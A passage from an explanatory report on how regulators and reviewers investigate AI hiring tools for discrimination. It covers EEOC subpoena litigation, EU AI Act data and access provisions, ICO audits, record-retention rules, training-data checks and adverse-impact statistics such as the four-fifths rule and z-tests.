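Cost is a more practical obstacle. A Kronos director estimated that the original subpoena covered more than 11 million documents, which would cost between $656,184 and $1,161,119 to produce. Kronos put the cost of the narrower version at $75,000, apparently without evidence, and the trial judge told each side to pay half. The Third Circuit sent this back too, more than five years after Sandy applied for the job. It asked the judge to consider whether the expense was more than Kronos should expect to bear as a cost of doing business, and said that a company outside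 the dispute should not have to bear as much as the accused employer.

### Psychological Dimensions

In June 2026, in *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Psychological Dimensions*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado refused to enforce two subpoenas against another maker of hiring assessments. The case concerns a woman who applied in 2020 to be a public information liaison at the Arapahoe County Sheriff's Office. Psychological Dimensions, a contractor, gave her a questionnaire of more than 430 questions. She did well enough to become one of three finalists and received an offer subject to further checks, but the sheriff's office withdrew it because she did not pass a second psychological examination. Her charge, as later amended, alleged retaliation and discrimination on many grounds, including sex and disability.

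The EEOC was interested in four questions on the first questionnaire, which asked applicants whether they had experienced sexual harassment at work, filed a formal complaint against an employer, been involved in a lawsuit, or appeared in other legal proceedings. An employer that avoided people who answered yes might be punishing them for using their legal rights. In August 2025 the agency demanded the assessment of everyone who had answered yes to any of these questions since January 2020, along with the contractor's correspondence with the sheriff's office about them. The EEOC (2026) described such information as central to its inquiry when it took the contractor to court.

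Judge R. Brooke Jackson agreed that discrimination might be inferred if people who answered yes consistently failed to get jobs. But the woman who filed the charge had answered no to all four questions and passed that stage, so whatever led to her rejection happened later. The judge would not let her claim be used to obtain third-party information unrelated to the discrimination she alleged.

The contractor had also missed the five-day deadline for objecting, but the judge was inclined to overlook this, unlike the court in Aerotek's case. He did not need to rule on the contractor's other objections, which were that compliance would take at least 1,500 hours, invade other applicants' medical privacy and expose trade secrets.

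The decision does not directly contradict *Kronos*, because Kroger admitted relying on Sandy's low score and the Colorado applicant had passed the assessment in question. Geography may also matter, because Colorado is in the Tenth Circuit, whose appeals court has been less generous to the EEOC than the Third Circuit was. Fisher Phillips' *10th Circuit Slaps Down EEOC Subpoena* (2012) reports on a case in which two men charged a railway with disability discrimination, and the court refused the EEOC's request for nationwide computer files on the railway's employees. Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC Subpoena Rejected by Tenth Circuit* describes a later case about a single worker at a laboratory company. The court would not let the EEOC have details of all the employees who had been pregnant or had asked for disability accommodations over at least three years.

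In September 2026, the EEOC appealed the Psychological Dimensions ruling to the Tenth Circuit (Elletson, 2026, *EEOC Turns To 10th Circ. In Subpoena Enforcement Fight*). The deference that *McLane* requires will make the appeal harder to win.

The ruling could hinder reviews of AI tools, because employers often screen people in stages. Suppose the CV scorer has a cut-off of 80. One woman scores 85 and is rejected after an interview, while another scores 60 and never reaches a recruiter. On Judge Jackson's reasoning, a charge from the first woman would probably not entitle the EEOC to the scores of women who fell below the cut-off, but a charge from the second would. The investigator therefore needs to find out early which stage eliminated the complainant. Neither woman knows her score, so the investigator has to rely on the employer or the vendor for this information.

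A commissioner's charge could avoid this problem because the commissioner can name the suspect questions or scoring tool directly. The EEOC notes that anyone can propose such a charge, and that since 1972 a commissioner has not needed reasonable cause to believe the law was broken before signing one; the investigation is supposed to establish whether that cause exists.

The EEOC's current dispute with Harvard illustrates how much the agency can ask for. The Harvard Crimson's *EEOC Doubles Down on Faculty Hiring Subpoena, Opposes Harvard’s Discovery Request* (2026) reports that the agency is suing to enforce a subpoena for faculty hiring records going back to 2018. It wants all the materials that applicants submitted, their demographic data, and records of the university's diversity work. The underlying charge alleges discrimination against white, Asian, straight and male applicants. Harvard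 has asked the court to dismiss the case. The dispute does not involve AI, but an investigator would need much the same material to examine a hiring tool properly, namely every application with the applicant's race and sex.

### Powers that do not depend on a rejected applicant

The EEOC can start an investigation without a charge only for age discrimination and for unequal pay between men and women. The EEOC's *Directed Investigations* explains that a district director can open one by writing to the employer. The employer has no right to ask the commission to revoke a subpoena in such a case. In age cases, EEOC staff may also enter and inspect workplaces and their records, under the rule reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Commission enforcement* (2024).

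Directed investigations into age discrimination look like the EEOC's best means of examining a hiring tool that nobody has complained about, since both the iTutorGroup case and the largest part of the Workday lawsuit are about age. But the agency rarely opens directed investigations. It opened 230 in fiscal 2016 but only 19 in 2023 and 30 in 2024, and ten years of these investigations led to eight lawsuits.

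Title VII has no equivalent for race and sex. It does allow the EEOC to conduct technical studies, and Newman reports that the ten senators had this power in mind when they wrote to the agency in 2020. Without a charge, such a study would probably have to rely on volunteers.

The EU AI Act gives regulators much more explicit rights to technical evidence. Under Article 74, a market surveillance authority can have full access to a vendor's documentation and to the datasets used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. Where appropriate, the vendor must provide remote access through a programming interface. The authority can get source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to check whether the system complies, and has already tried testing and checking based on the data and documents, or found these methods insufficient. Starting with the data and documents makes sense for a machine-learned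 CV scorer, because its code may be ordinary and reveal little about who gets a high score.

Article 77 of the EU AI Act, *Powers of authorities protecting fundamental rights*, lets equality bodies request documents and a technical test. Under the 2024 text, a body that asked a company for documentation also had to inform the market surveillance authority. The right to request a test is especially useful to a body with no engineers of its own.

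In July 2026 the EU amended *Article 77* of its AI Act to cover "information" as well as documentation and to require it in machine-readable form, which makes it easier to analyse thousands of records. But equality bodies, which could previously go straight to the company, now appear to have to send requests through the market surveillance authority. This could help a small equality body that companies ignore, or slow it down if the other authority has different priorities. Ireland's equality body, IHREC, is already worried about how governments will read the article. In its *Letter to Department of Enterprise Tourism and Employment*, IHREC welcomes parts of a draft EU guidance note, including its broad view of access to documents, but warns that other parts could narrow the powers too much.

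These powers will not help much with hiring tools for another year, because companies do not yet have to write the documentation that authorities would ask to see. The delay that the European Commission proposed in 2025 is now law. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendments took effect. According to the National Law Review, they moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems in employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their makers change the design significantly, so an authority may first have to argue about whether retraining a model counts as a significant change.

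**The United Kingdom.** The ICO audited recruitment vendors in 2023 and 2024 with their consent, which probably led to more candid conversations. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, it can also compel a company to answer questions by issuing an information notice, or to submit to an audit by issuing an assessment notice.

The audits found practices that a complaint would have been unlikely to reveal. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics. Some vendors collected far more personal information than they needed, in some cases from job sites and social media, and kept it indefinitely to build databases of candidates without the candidates' knowledge. People filtered out of such a database receive no rejection to complain about, because they never applied for a job.

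The later work for *Recruitment rewired* moved from vendors to employers. This filled a gap, because a vendor can show that its product has a human review feature but usually not that anyone uses it.

**US insurance.** State insurance regulators can examine a company's conduct periodically, even if no customer has complained. Their national association, the NAIC, has drafted a four-part questionnaire, the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, to give examiners a common set of questions. About a dozen states signed up to pilot it in 2026. Examiners use the first part to find out how many AI models the insurer uses, for which tasks, and how many affect consumers. The other parts cover the company's governance of AI, details of its high-risk models, and the data that goes into them, including whether it came from an outside supplier.

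Hiring regulators would also do well to start by asking how many AI systems a company uses. An employer may have bought its CV scorer from one company, its video interviews from another, and its scheduling software from a third that has since added a ranking feature. An investigator who asks only about "the algorithm" could receive a truthful answer that covers only one of them. Because the company fills in the questionnaire itself, the examiner still needs to check some of the answers against contracts, logs or the system itself.

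**Texas.** The state's AI act gives the attorney general a list of things to demand from a developer or deployer, but the power does start with a complaint, submitted through the attorney general's website. The attorney general can ask for:

- a high-level description of the system's purpose, intended use and benefits
- the type of data used to train it
- high-level descriptions of the inputs and outputs
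- the measures by which the company judges its performance
- its known limitations
- a high-level description of monitoring and safeguards after release
- any other relevant documentation reasonably necessary for the investigation

Most of these are descriptions that a company can write after the demand arrives. The EEOC's list in *Kronos* mainly covered existing material, such as studies, scores and correspondence, which is harder for a company to present favorably. The difference matters especially in Texas because the act requires intent to discriminate. A high-level description of a CV scorer is unlikely to contain evidence of intent, but an old email about why someone chose a particular training set might. To get that email, the attorney general would have to rely on the last item on the Texas list.

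### How long the records last

A subpoena cannot recover records a company has lawfully deleted. US federal rules require private employers to keep hiring records for one year after making the record or the hiring decision, whichever is later. State and local governments must keep theirs for two years. Once a worker files a charge, the employer must keep all relevant records until the case ends, including the applications and test papers of other candidates for the same job.

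These rules were written for employers and paper files and do not mention model versions. It is unclear whether a vendor that is not the employer's agent has to keep anything before it learns of a case. In Colorado, the contractor received the subpoenas more than five years after the woman had applied. A vendor that retrained its model every month would have replaced it about 60 times by then. If the vendor had not saved the version that scored her, an investigator could test only a later one.

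California's rules from October 2025 require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The rules define this data to include the results and any data used to develop or customise a system.

Under the EU AI Act, vendors will have to keep technical documentation for ten years after putting a high-risk system on the market. Vendors and deployers will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. An employer that kept its logs for only six months could delete many of them before it learned of a discrimination complaint, because American workers have 180 days to file a charge with the EEOC, and 300 days in most states.

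By contrast, data protection law bars British and European companies from keeping personal data for longer than they need, and the ICO criticised vendors for keeping it too long. A company may therefore have a legitimate reason for having deleted the scores a reviewer wants to see.

The table lists what a reviewer of a hiring tool would ask for. The US federal periods apply to private employers with no charge pending, and the EU periods will apply to hiring tools from December 2027.

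| Item | What it can reveal | Minimum time a company must keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and instructions for use | Whether the employer uses the tool for a job it was not designed for | EU: 10 years, as part of the vendor's documentation. US federal: no specific period for vendors |
| Inputs, such as CVs and test answers | What information about each applicant went into the score, including possible proxies | US federal: 1 year. California: 4 years |
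| Model versions | Which model scored the complainant, and whether the vendor's tests were of that model | EU: 10 years for the documentation. US federal: no specific period |
| Logs and scores | How each group fared, and at which stage each applicant dropped out | EU: 6 months for logs. US federal: 1 year if part of the hiring record. California: 4 years |
| Thresholds | Who chose the cut-off, when, and whether anyone changed it | US federal: 1 year if part of the hiring record. California: 4 years |
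| Vendor contracts | Who controls the settings and the data, and who agreed to test for bias | No specific period in these rules |
| Human review | How often recruiters open rejected applications or overrule a score | EU: 6 months if the system logs it. US federal: 1 year if part of the hiring record |
| Complaints | Whether other applicants reported the same problem, and what the company did about it | No specific period for informal complaints. US federal: until the case ends, if relevant to a charge |

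## What reviewers examine in training data

Training data can help a reviewer understand why a hiring tool favours some applicants, but it usually can't show whether the tool does. The old applications used to train a CV scorer may reflect past recruiters' prejudices, but they don't include the employer's cut-off score or the number of women who passed it last month.

Bad training data does not in itself violate Title VII. A disparate impact complaint starts with the tool's effect on applicants. The training data can then help show that the tool's score caused the gap between groups. It also helps with the last step of the legal test, which is showing that a less harmful alternative exists. If the gap comes from a poor choice of training examples, a model trained on better ones might serve the employer just as well.

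It makes sense for reviewers to do the checks in the order the vendor did the work, from collecting the data to releasing the model.

### Where the data came from and who is missing

The reviewer needs to know whose applications the vendor used and why they were originally collected. Almost all the recruitment vendors the ICO audited had trained and tested their tools on candidate information they already held from their customers. In many cases they could not show that the new use was compatible with the original purpose. The ICO raised this as a privacy problem, but it also matters for discrimination. An employer collects CVs to fill a vacancy, and its notes on them may record quick decisions about whom to call, which are a poor measure of ability.

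One company built a database of candidates from job networking sites and data sellers. When it bought profiles in bulk, it did not check where the sellers had got them. A company that does this can't really know who is missing from its data. People without a public profile on a job site are probably missing, and they are unlikely to be a random sample of workers.

Developers have begun to generate artificial training data with language models, which makes any bias harder to trace (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026, *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*). A reviewer should therefore ask whether the CVs in the training data came from real applicants.

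Underrepresented groups matter because training usually reduces the model's total error over all examples. If 40 of 2,000 applications come from people over 60, the model can be wrong about all 40 and still be right 98% of the time.

To decide who is missing, the reviewer needs a comparison group, usually the people who might apply for the job rather than the whole population. Most vendors in the ICO's audits knew that imbalances could cause bias, but not all had used sampling to correct them. Some had tried to strip out demographic details instead, and others had accepted the risk. A maker of game-based assessments did better by asking candidates for demographic details in an optional survey after the game, then using the answers to check that its training and test data were representative. It put data from those who hadn't answered into a third dataset for a further test.

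### What the label measures

Even a representative dataset is of little use if its label, the outcome the model learns to predict, records the wrong thing. Vendors of hiring tools have few good labels to choose from.

The label "hired" is available for every applicant, but it records what recruiters decided. Performance ratings exist only for people who got the job. If an employer hired 450 of 2,000 applicants, a model trained on ratings learns from those 450 and has to extrapolate to the other 1,550. As a result, it can overestimate or underestimate a group. For example, if recruiters hired only women who were clearly better than the men, the women in the data will have unusually good ratings, and the model may overestimate women in general.

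Length of service has a different problem, which is that it doesn't show why someone left. An employee who left after a year may have been bad at the job, found a better one, or had a manager who harassed her. A model trained to predict who stays could give lower scores to applicants who resemble employees who were harassed.

For customer-service work, the share of calls that each person resolves is a closer measure of actual performance, although newer staff may get the worst shifts and the angriest callers. Every label has such problems, so the reviewer should ask why the vendor chose this one and what evidence links it to good work. If the vendor answers "we predict who gets an interview", the label reflects screening decisions rather than performance on the job.

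The ICO also recommended that vendors label unusual cases clearly and accurately, such as an applicant who turned down an offer. If the vendor labels her "not hired", the model learns that CVs like hers are weak.

### How a proxy replaces a deleted column

Suppose the vendor has old applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women who were equally qualified. Recruiters hired 300 of the men but, purely out of prejudice, only 150 of the women. The vendor deletes the sex column before training, but the data still shows who had taken a career break, as 400 of the women and 50 of the men had. The recruiters ignored breaks, so women had a 15% chance of being hired and men a 30% chance, whether or not they had taken one.

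| | Women hired | Men hired | Everyone hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career break | 60 of 400 | 15 of 50 | 75 of 450 (17%) |
| No career break | 90 of 600 | 285 of 950 | 375 of 1,550 (24%) |

The model can learn only from the last column, so it gives people a score of 17 if they took a career break and 24 if they didn't. With a cut-off of 20, it passes 950 men (95%) and 600 women (60%). The impact ratio (the women's pass rate divided by the men's) is 0.63. The model penalizes career breaks, although nobody had done so before, and the 50 men who took one also fail.

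This dataset would pass a check for representativeness because half the applicants are women, but the label is faulty. A reviewer could find the fault by asking for a count of applicants and hires by sex, if someone had recorded each applicant's sex.

Deleting the career-break column would help in this example, but a real CV contains many other hints of the applicant's gender, such as a first name or playing women's lacrosse. With enough of these hints, the model could tell most of the men from the women, and its scores would approach 30 and 15. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) makes this objection to "fairness through unawareness", the practice of leaving the protected trait out.

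A reviewer can test how much the remaining columns reveal by trying to predict the trait from them. In the example, guessing "woman" for everyone with a break and "man" for everyone else is right for 1,350 of the 2,000 people, or 68%, compared with 50% by chance. This shows that the data contain a proxy for the trait, but not that the model uses it.

Ferrara describes a test that measures a model's use of proxies more directly. It first calculates how much each feature raised or lowered each person's score. A second model then predicts the protected trait from those contributions alone. If its predictions are better than chance, Ferrara concludes that the first model treats the groups differently. This standard of equal treatment is stricter than the one in American discrimination law. For example, a haulage company has good reason to want experience of driving lorries, which more men than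 women have. After a positive result, the reviewer should therefore check whether the features are relevant to the job before finding discrimination.

### Cleaning, splitting and today's applicants

Before training, the vendor cleans the data by removing duplicates, filling in blanks and discarding records that its software can't read. This can change who is in the dataset. For example, if the software doesn't recognise foreign qualifications and leaves that field blank, dropping every CV with a blank there will remove many immigrants. The reviewer should ask for the number of people in each group before and after cleaning.

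The vendor also needs to set some records aside for testing. A model can do well on the records it was trained on mainly by memorising them, so testing it on the same records can hide errors and bias. The ICO found that vendors generally kept training and test data separate. But at the company that had bought profiles in bulk, it wasn't clear how this worked in practice, and the company had split its records at random without checking that each part was representative. The ICO suggests k-fold cross-validation for vendors with little data. The vendor divides the records into, say, five parts, trains the model on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats this until every part has been used for testing.

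Keeping test records separate from training records does not correct bad labels. In the career-break example, both sets would contain the same kind of prejudiced decisions. Penalizing career breaks would help the model match those decisions slightly better, and the vendor could report this as accuracy. A reviewer who is told that a tool is 90% accurate should ask what outcome it predicts.

Finally, the reviewer compares the training data with current applicants. Most of the vendors in the ICO's audits had trained one shared model on data from all their customers. Sharma and Molamohammadi warn that a tool trained on one company's data can show bias at another with different applicants. One vendor avoided this by training a separate version for each recruiter, using only that recruiter's candidates. But a small employer may have too few applicants from some groups to train a model on.

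Applicants also change over time. A model trained on CVs from 2019 learned from text that people mostly wrote themselves, but many applicants now use a chatbot. The tool's own results can also enter the training data. One tool in the ICO's audits learned from its own grades after recruiters corrected them. This could improve its accuracy, but it could also keep training the model on recruiters' personal preferences.

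### What Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 turns most of these checks into duties for vendors of high-risk systems, although for hiring tools the duties start only in December 2027. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the text as amended in July 2026. A vendor's data practices must cover:

- the origin of the data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collecting it
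- preparation, including labelling and cleaning
- assumptions about what the data measure and represent
- whether the vendor has enough suitable data, and any gaps that prevent compliance
- possible biases that are likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and measures to detect, prevent and reduce them

The examination for bias should pay particular attention to systems whose outputs influence later inputs, like the tool that learned from corrected grades.

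The datasets must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, and the vendor must make them as complete and accurate as it can. Their statistical properties must suit the groups on whom deployers will use the system, and the data must reflect the place and setting of use. A vendor can meet these standards with a combination of datasets, so a gap in one is not necessarily a breach.

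Article 10 uses words like "sufficiently" because no real dataset is perfect, but this leaves reviewers without a numerical threshold to enforce. The article seems weakest on labels. It requires vendors to formulate assumptions about what their data measure, but does not expressly require them to prove those assumptions. A vendor could state that past hiring decisions indicate ability without testing whether they do. A reviewer would then have to argue that the duty to examine data for bias also covers the label.

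### Using sensitive data to look for bias

A vendor has to know who belongs to an ethnic group to check whether its data disadvantages that group. With some exceptions, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on the list, so bias by sex or age is easier to study. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses Article 10(5), the AI Act's original provision for this conflict between data protection and anti-discrimination law.

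The 2026 amendments moved that answer to a new Article 4a, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Processing of special categories of personal data for bias detection and correction*. A vendor of a high-risk system may use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, on six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work.
- The vendor limits reuse of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces identifying details with codes.
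- Only authorised people have access, and the vendor documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The vendor deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The vendor's records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Recital 70 of the act describes this use as a matter of substantial public interest, one of the grounds on which the GDPR allows exceptions.

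In hiring, the vendor has the model, but the employer may be the one that knows applicants' ethnicity. Read literally, the ban on access by other parties would stop them from combining the model with that data under this exception, and could also make it hard to give the data to an outside auditor. Deleting the data protects applicants, but a regulator may then have the vendor's reasons for using it and no way to repeat the analysis.

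Article 4a also extends the permission to deployers and to makers of systems that are not high-risk, but does not require them to look for bias. An employer that wants to check a tool for ethnic bias therefore has a clearer legal route than before.

Technical standards are unlikely to help vendors much in deciding when the exception applies. Davenport explains in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* why the European standards committee left the exception's conditions out of its draft data standard. The conditions grant a permission and impose no requirement, and the committee did not know how to standardise phrases such as "strictly necessary", which is still in Article 4a.

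The guesses that British vendors made from names and CVs are inadequate because they covered only gender, ethnicity and age, in broad categories, and could not reveal bias against disabled people. Information that employers collect from new hires for equality monitoring would be more accurate, but it would leave out everyone the tool had rejected, and the ICO thinks that reusing it to test for bias is unlikely to comply with the law.

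### The Earnest settlement

The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office has objected to a credit model's inputs and the lack of testing. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025) reports the office's July 2025 settlement with Earnest, a private student loan company. Earnest denied the allegations and settled to avoid litigation.

*Assurance of Discontinuance*, a settlement document from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, describes a model that scored applicants for student loan refinancing. Staff chose variables and weights that they expected to predict default. Until September 2017, one variable was the Cohort Default Rate, a US Department of Education figure for how often borrowers from a given college default. An applicant's score therefore depended partly on whether other people from the same college had repaid their loans. The attorney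 general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants and violated the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

This proxy is harder to judge than women's lacrosse on a CV, because a college's default rate is plausibly related to an applicant's risk of default. Earnest might have argued that the variable was useful enough to justify its effect. The settlement document gives no approval rates by race and no evidence of how well the variable predicted repayment, so an outsider can't tell whether that argument would have succeeded.

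The labels were also a problem. Earnest later built a model for new student loans and, according to the attorney general, designed it at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. Until 2018, underwriters had been free to override the refinancing model, with no written policy on how to do so. They could, for instance, give better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, and internal messages discussed individual underwriters' biases. Whether a borrower eventually repays is a much better label than an underwriter's decision, although a lender has no such record for people it turned down.

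The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had failed to test its models for disparate impact or for the effect of particular inputs. Company policy required written certification that each new lending criterion complied with its fair lending policy, but the compliance officer never received one. The office treated these failures as unfair or deceptive practices under state consumer protection law, which goes further than Title VII on this point.

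Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to stop using the Cohort Default Rate and a college's rank in its models. It must test its models for fair lending every year and after events such as an update. It must also keep an inventory of each model's training and test data, training algorithms, parameters, dates of use and test results. For each applicant, it must keep the inputs, the model's prediction, the decision and any later repayment history. The attorney general can ask for raw data about Massachusetts consumers to check compliance.

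It makes sense to combine annual tests with the removal of the two variables Earnest agreed to drop, because a new model could learn the same pattern from other variables, and the tests can detect that.

### When the deployer cannot produce the data

Earnest could answer for its training data because it designed its own models, but an employer that buys a CV scorer from a vendor usually can't. Sharma and Molamohammadi write that employers often receive only high-level summaries from vendors, and that auditors have limited access to training data. The vendor may have bought the data from a supplier or built its tool from other companies' components. It may also refuse access by claiming trade secrecy. A government agency can often overcome that objection with a subpoena, as the EEOC did with Kronos, but an outside auditor can't issue one.

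Privacy law is another obstacle, since the ICO tells vendors to delete training and test datasets once they no longer need them.

General-purpose models pose a more basic problem, because neither the vendor nor the employer has a copy of the training data. A vendor can now build a CV scorer without training anything, by instructing a large language model to rate each CV out of 100. The model was trained on an enormous body of text, most of it unrelated to hiring, and even its maker would struggle to say which documents caused it to rate career breaks poorly.

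It is unclear how well Article 10 applies to a tool built on a language model that the vendor did not train. If a system is developed without training a model, the article's standards apply only to the test data. The vendor could argue that its product was developed this way, and a regulator could answer that someone trained the language model inside it.

A reviewer in this position can ask for other material, such as the summary of training content that the EU AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish. The summary may show the main sources but is too general to explain anyone's score. Fine-tuning data, the extra examples a vendor uses to adapt a general model to a task, is far more useful. If the vendor used 5,000 CVs that recruiters had marked, the reviewer can check their origin, labels and proxies as in any other training set.

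The prompt, the written instructions given to the model with each CV, may reveal even more. It might tell the model to prefer candidates with unbroken employment, a preference that the model in the career-break example acquired by accident. The NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) records a presentation to US insurance regulators by Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a firm that rates insurers. He said that a company using generative AI should know what prompts it uses, because its output is otherwise harder to explain. He added that a modern system may also include retrieved information, memory and tools. If the CV scorer looks up the CVs of the employer's best current staff for comparison, a reviewer should examine those CVs much like training data.

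The reviewer should also ask for the evaluation set (the CVs on which the vendor tested the tool), the results for each group, and the version tested. Somebody decided what score each CV deserved, so the question about labels applies here too. The results may be out of date if the language model has changed since the test. Imsirovic noted that a vendor's update can change how a system behaves even if the customer changes nothing, and that contractual rights to test a system or receive notice of important updates can be hard to obtain.

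A reviewer can learn a good deal from these substitutes about what the vendor added, but very little about what the language model had already learned. The reviewer has to test the system itself to find that out.

### Whether to look at data or outcomes

Given these obstacles, a reviewer might reasonably skip the training data and examine only which applicants are selected. Outcomes are what harm applicants, and parts that look harmless separately can produce bias together. Sharma and Molamohammadi give the example of a program that extracts information from CVs. It may show no bias by itself but contribute to discrimination when an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off. They recommend auditing the whole system as the employer uses it, and inspecting one vendor's dataset could not replace such an audit.

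But outcomes exist only after a tool has rejected people, and they are informative only if there are enough applicants and someone has recorded their sex or ethnicity. Equal outcomes can also be misleading because, as Ferrara points out, a model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so the effects cancel out. The CV scorer could add points for women without career breaks and deduct points from women who have taken them. Men and women might then pass at the same rate, while a capable woman would still be rejected because she had taken a break.

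Pass rates are also a poor guide to fixing the problem. A reviewer who knows only that 95% of men and 60% of women pass might tell the employer to lower the cut-off. In the career-break example, any cut-off low enough to help the women with breaks would let everyone through. A reviewer who examines the hiring records can see that the fault lies in the label, which is based on past recruiters' decisions, and that the vendor should train a new model on a better one.

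It makes sense for reviewers to start with reliable outcomes when they have them, because these show whether there is a gap to explain. Reviewers should not have to wait to ask about the label and the main inputs, since these questions take little effort to ask and reviewers cannot answer them from pass rates. If no employer has used the tool yet, reviewers have only the training data and whatever tests someone can run.

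## Measuring differences between groups in a tool's decisions

A reviewer who has a hiring tool's outcomes usually starts by calculating each group's selection rate and impact ratio. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool advances. The impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

$$\text{selection rate} = \frac{\text{applicants advanced}}{\text{all applicants}} \qquad \text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{group's selection rate}}{\text{highest selection rate}}$$

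If the CV scorer advances 60 of 200 men (30%) and 21 of 100 women (21%), the women's impact ratio is 21% divided by 30%, or 0.70. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) points out that the ratio works for almost any tool because nobody has to know which applicants would have been good at the job.

### The four-fifths rule and its exceptions

The four-fifths rule comes from section 4D of the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not treat a higher ratio that way. (The EEOC's agenda has it rescinding the Guidelines with effect from January 2027, although the National Law Review notes that this would not bind other agencies.)

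The 0.8 threshold has exceptions. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a special recruitment drive brought in an unusual pool of women or minority applicants. A ratio above 0.8 may still count if the gap is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged one group from applying.

The agencies' question-and-answer guide, the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, gives two examples. In the first, an employer hires 3 of 20 men and 1 of 10 women. The ratio of the women's hiring rate to the men's is 0.67, but the agencies would not demand a validation study over four hires. In the second, an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, which rules out 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of white people nationally. The pass rates are 90% and 96%, so the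 ratio is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected, and the agencies would treat that as adverse impact. When nearly everyone passes, pass rates can't be far apart, so a reviewer should compare rejection rates as well.

### Whether chance could explain the gap

Suppose the tool treats men and women alike, so that everyone has the same chance *p* of advancing. The two selection rates will still differ a little by luck. For a group of *n* people, the variance of the selection rate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the variance of the difference between two groups is the sum of their variances. The square root of that sum, the standard error, is the typical size of a gap due to luck. Nobody knows *p*, so the reviewer estimates it by putting both groups together. Dividing the actual gap by the standard error gives the two-proportion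 z-test:

$$z = \frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}} \qquad \hat{p} = \frac{\text{everyone advanced}}{\text{everyone who applied}}$$

Here *r* is each group's selection rate. If the groups have the same chance of being selected, *z* will fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about 5% of the time. Statisticians conventionally call a result outside that range significant.

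| | Small pool | Large pool |
|---|---|---|
| Men advanced | 60 of 200 (30%) | 6,000 of 20,000 (30%) |
| Women advanced | 21 of 100 (21%) | 2,700 of 10,000 (27%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Combined rate | 27% | 29% |
| Standard error | 5.44 percentage points | 0.556 percentage points |
| *z* | 9 / 5.44 = 1.66 | 3 / 0.556 = 5.40 |
| Below four-fifths? | Yes | No |
| Significant at 5%? | No | Yes |

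In the small pool, a neutral tool would produce a gap at least this big about one time in ten. The investigator therefore can't rule out luck, but the result doesn't show that the tool is fair either. If women's true chance were 21% and men's 30%, a test on 300 people would miss the difference about three times in five. The Guidelines allow the investigator to look at a longer period, or at results from the same procedure elsewhere. With 40% more applicants and the same rates, the gap would reach statistical significance.

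Chance does not plausibly explain the gap in the large pool, since a neutral tool would produce such a gap less than once in ten million tries. The investigator still has to decide whether the gap matters. If women had advanced at the same rate as men, 300 more of them would have advanced, which seems enough to ask the employer for an explanation. But the Guidelines do not define practical significance, so the employer could reasonably argue that a gap of three percentage points is too small to matter.

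Reviewers also disagree about how to combine the two tests. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) counts adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the gap is statistically significant. Neither pool would meet both conditions. This standard is stricter than the Guidelines, under which agencies normally use the four-fifths rule alone unless the numbers are very small or very large.

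A 5% significance level means that a neutral tool would fail the test 5% of the time. A significant result alone doesn't give the probability that a particular tool is neutral, because that also depends on what else the investigator knows about the tool. Morgan (2010), in *Statistical Significance Standards for Basic Adverse Impact Analysis*, makes the common mistake of describing the 5% level as a 95% probability that a finding did not occur by chance.

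There is also more than one z-test. An article from IPMA-HR, an association of public-sector personnel managers, says that the same data can give at least five different values of *z*. For the small pool, common variants give values between about 1.5 and 1.7, so the choice of test doesn't change the conclusion. It could when *z* is close to 1.96.

### When to use an exact test

The z-test relies on an approximation that is inaccurate when there are very few people. Fisher's exact test counts the possible outcomes instead. Take the employer that hired three men and one woman from 20 men and 10 women. If four names were drawn at random from that group, exactly one would be a woman's in 11,400 of the 27,405 possible draws, or 42%, more often than any other number of women. The employer's impact ratio of 0.67 is therefore the most likely result of picking at random.

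Morgan reports that in 2010 the OFCCP, which then audited federal contractors, used Fisher's test for samples under 30 with fewer than five people in each subgroup. The test tends to miss real gaps, and some statisticians use an adjustment called the mid-p correction to make it more likely to detect them. The test also assumes that the number of people selected is fixed in advance, which fits an employer with four vacancies better than a CV scorer that passes everyone above 80.

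In *Testing for adverse impact when sample size is small*, Collins and Morris (2008) compared several statistical tests and found that all had low power in small samples, meaning they often missed real differences between groups. The ordinary z-test did reasonably well except in extremely small samples.

### Choices that change the answer

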